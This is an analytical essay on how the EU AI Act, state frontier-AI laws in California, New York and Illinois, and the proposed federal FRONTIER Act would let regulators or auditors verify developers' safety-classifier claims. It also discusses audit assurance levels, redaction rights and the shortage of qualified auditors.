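The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. It must describe how the developer tested the model and how it selected and filtered the training data. Officials can therefore ask for details that OpenAI left out of its gpt-oss model card, although the Act exempts many open-source models from the documentation requirement.

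Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test their models against attack, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, or individual calculations.

The Commission can request any further information it needs to judge compliance. If that information is not enough, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. A developer that relies on a classifier to reduce systemic risk could hardly argue that the classifier's logs are irrelevant, even though the Act focuses on models and a classifier is separate software.

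These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. Developers of models that were already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026, and can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories should normally have independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, but they can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they look for qualified evaluators and find none. After release, they should give some outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. This access is close to what Charnock and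 colleagues asked for, and it means the code focuses more on testing than the state laws do.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarizes their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has a similar structure but allows only 72 hours for incident reports.

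*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. Verification is so far the weaker part of the law. Neither California nor New York requires an independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). An outsider can read a company's framework and compare it with how the product behaves, but cannot demand the records behind it. *Trust but Verify* concludes that California needs a stronger system for evaluation.

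Employees may be the best source of evidence in California, where the law protects staff who report serious risks. New York's law has no such provision.

### Illinois

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but delays the framework and the annual audit until 2028. The audit applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

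The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither must have a financial interest in the other, and the payment must not depend on the result. The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

Illinois's auditor mainly checks whether the developer did what it said it would. The auditor reports on whether the developer substantially complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own framework, and assesses its internal controls. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to test its safeguards. The auditor can check that those tests took place, but doesn't have to attack the classifier or decide whether it is strong enough.

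This gives developers a reason to promise little. A company that commits to running its classifier on every product can fail the audit because of one forgotten API, while a company that commits to "appropriate safeguards" will probably pass. A compliance audit is still useful, since many of the failures in earlier cases happened because the company didn't do what it intended, but its value depends on how specific the framework is.

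The law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Because this rule is in the same section as the audit requirement, the auditor's remit should include the claim about classifiers even if the developer made it in a blog post. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company subject to the audit, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

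Incident reports would often not reveal a gap in a safeguard's coverage. Illinois counts unauthorized access to a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, and switching off a classifier is not in itself an incident. Anthropic's contractor platforms had no filter for eleven months, but this would probably not have required a report, since the company found no clear misuse.

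The three state laws cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which leaves out some models. OpenAI used about 2.1 million H100-hours to train gpt-oss-120b. At roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second per H100, that is about 8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. A state-mandated audit of OpenAI would therefore not have to examine the filtering claim for that model.

### The FRONTIER Act

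A federal bill, H.R. 9925, would add a judgment on whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four cosponsors on July 23, 2026. The House referred it to two committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no later step as of September. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that cosponsor Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill that month and add rules on containing models in response to the Hugging Face incident. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

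The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers, those with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years, to undergo an annual audit of compliance with their own frameworks. The audit resembles the one in Illinois, but the auditor could also demand access to staff and systems. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would make it harder for developers to rely on vague promises.

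A very large developer, with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over the same period, would also have to hire an independent verification organization licensed by the government. The organization would judge whether the company's framework, monitoring and safeguards are good enough, and report at least every six months. If new information undermined an earlier favorable finding, it would have to say so within seven days. It would send its reports to the government and the company at the same time, and would have to disclose in them any important limits on its access.

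The weakest part of this design is the bill's standard for acceptable safeguards, which is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier can estimate how much effort a jailbreak takes, but weighing a possible cure for a disease against a possible epidemic is a political judgment. A very useful model could also pass with poor safeguards. A better standard would set a maximum level of risk, or require developers to adopt any safeguard whose benefits clearly exceed its cost.

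Verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over disasters involving models they had assessed, except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. They could still lose their licenses if models they had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. This may be a reasonable trade while few firms can do the work, but it makes the government's willingness to revoke licenses very important.

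The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could allow a model only while specified safeguards, such as a certain classifier, are running. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), this would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on those grounds, and each order would have to state its basis. Anthropic got no such public explanation in June.

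In exchange, the bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Illinois's audit requirement could therefore disappear before anyone has completed an audit. The federal requirement would be stronger for the largest developers, but only once the government had written the rules and licensed a verifier able to take on clients.

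### One claim under each law

The table shows who could check the claim that a developer's classifiers cover all its public products, assuming the developer and its models are large enough for each law to apply.

| Law | Who could check | With what evidence | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The AI Office or experts the Commission appoints | Documentation, further information on request, technical access to the model | August 2026 |
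| California SB 53 | The public; state officials if they investigate | The published framework and transparency reports; reports from staff | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The public; state officials if they investigate | The published framework | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor the developer hires | All materials reasonably necessary | 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | An auditor the developer hires | Materials, records, staff and systems | One year after the bill becomes law |
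| FRONTIER Act, verification | A licensed organization the developer hires | The same, with ongoing monitoring | One year after the government licenses the first available verifier |

An Illinois auditor could start with a list of every public route to each model, taken from billing or network records rather than from the safety team. The auditor would then compare the number of exchanges on each route with the number the classifier scored. If the classifier scored all 10 million chatbot exchanges but none of the 2 million API exchanges, the claim that it covers all public traffic is false.

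The same audit could confirm the claim and still miss a serious gap. Anthropic's contractor platforms were not public products, so a similar lapse would not make the announcement false. The counts also would not show whether the classifier can stop a determined attacker. Of the three American reviews in the table, only the FRONTIER Act's verification would clearly require someone to judge whether it can.

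Illinois sets no deadline for finishing the first audit, so the public might not see a report until late 2028 or even 2029. By then the developer will probably have replaced both the classifier and the model.

### AI Assurance Levels

Two auditors could both confirm the claim about classifiers after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

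AAL-1 matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mostly draws conclusions about a particular system. In the classifier example, the auditor might test the chatbot and the API but accept the company's list of products. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole organization. This auditor would check the product list against internal records.

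At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors make even fewer assumptions and examine the full range of relevant systems and internal processes. AAL-4 should let them rule out significant deception by the company, such as forged logs or a hidden way to access the model. Brundage and colleagues say neither level is feasible yet. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

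Illinois gives auditors enough access for something like AAL-2, but an auditor who accepts much of the company's account might also satisfy the law. The audit report must describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information reviewed, so a careful reader could estimate the level. Requiring auditors to state the level would be simple and would make reports easier to compare.

An audit result can also become outdated, whatever its assurance level. Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, with automated monitoring between full audits. For example, a finding that a classifier covers every product should expire when the company launches a new product. The FRONTIER Act's seven-day reports come closer to this approach than Illinois's annual audit does.

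### Who decides what the public sees

A developer in Illinois has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of an audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer makes the redactions itself and has to give a reason for them. It can redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The state agency and attorney general also receive the redacted version, and the law creates no procedure for challenging the redactions.

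In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting evaluators inside companies. He wanted to keep the right to redact sensitive or proprietary information, though not findings that were merely unfavorable. Some researchers object to letting companies redact at all. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Responding to Amodei's proposal, Chiodo said a company that starts by reserving such a right has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

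Chiodo's position is too strict, because a report that includes a working jailbreak would help attackers more than the public. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing summaries or redacted reports and giving the full versions to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. That is sensible as long as someone outside the company can read the full report and overrule a bad redaction.

The FRONTIER Act partly does this. The Under Secretary would receive verifiers' reports directly and would have 30 days to review any redaction that federal or participating state officials thought went too far. But the bill lets companies redact their "risk-prevention mechanisms". A developer could use this to hide which products have a classifier, arguing that attackers would look for those without one. The public should at least learn whether the auditor found the original claim true.

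### Who can do the audits

Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because it cannot audit a role that none of its members understand. He also thinks auditors need access to staff more than to files, since a million documents can be as useless as none. This supports the FRONTIER Act's explicit right of access to staff. Illinois's wording mentions only "materials", which a developer might read as excluding interviews.

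Few organizations have such teams, and the rules on independence narrow the choice further. Illinois requires auditors to have worked with technical experts in frontier AI safety, and many of those experts have worked for the developers. The state's ban on financial interests doesn't cover friendships with staff or hopes of a future job. Edwards calls placing auditors alongside employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between companies and auditors, but strict limits would worsen the shortage in the short run.

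The laws handle the shortage of qualified evaluators differently. The EU code excuses a developer that looks for one and cannot find one. Under the FRONTIER Act, the period for verification would not begin until the government had licensed an organization with capacity, and verifiers could subcontract specialized work. Congress's audit office would report each year on how many verifiers exist and whether they are independent of the industry. Illinois has no exception for a lack of auditors, so developers may end up hiring general accounting or consulting firms that bring in a few AI specialists. Such firms could probably reconcile traffic logs and sample customer files well but would be less suited to judging a jailbreak test.

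Brundage and colleagues recommend accrediting auditors and creating a nonprofit body to supervise them, modeled on the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, the auditing institute where Brundage works, praises the FRONTIER Act's "strong auditing provisions" but asks for further changes. AVERI has an interest in more auditing, but its concern about quality is sound, because if the only qualification is that a developer is willing to hire the firm, the easiest auditor to satisfy will get the most work.
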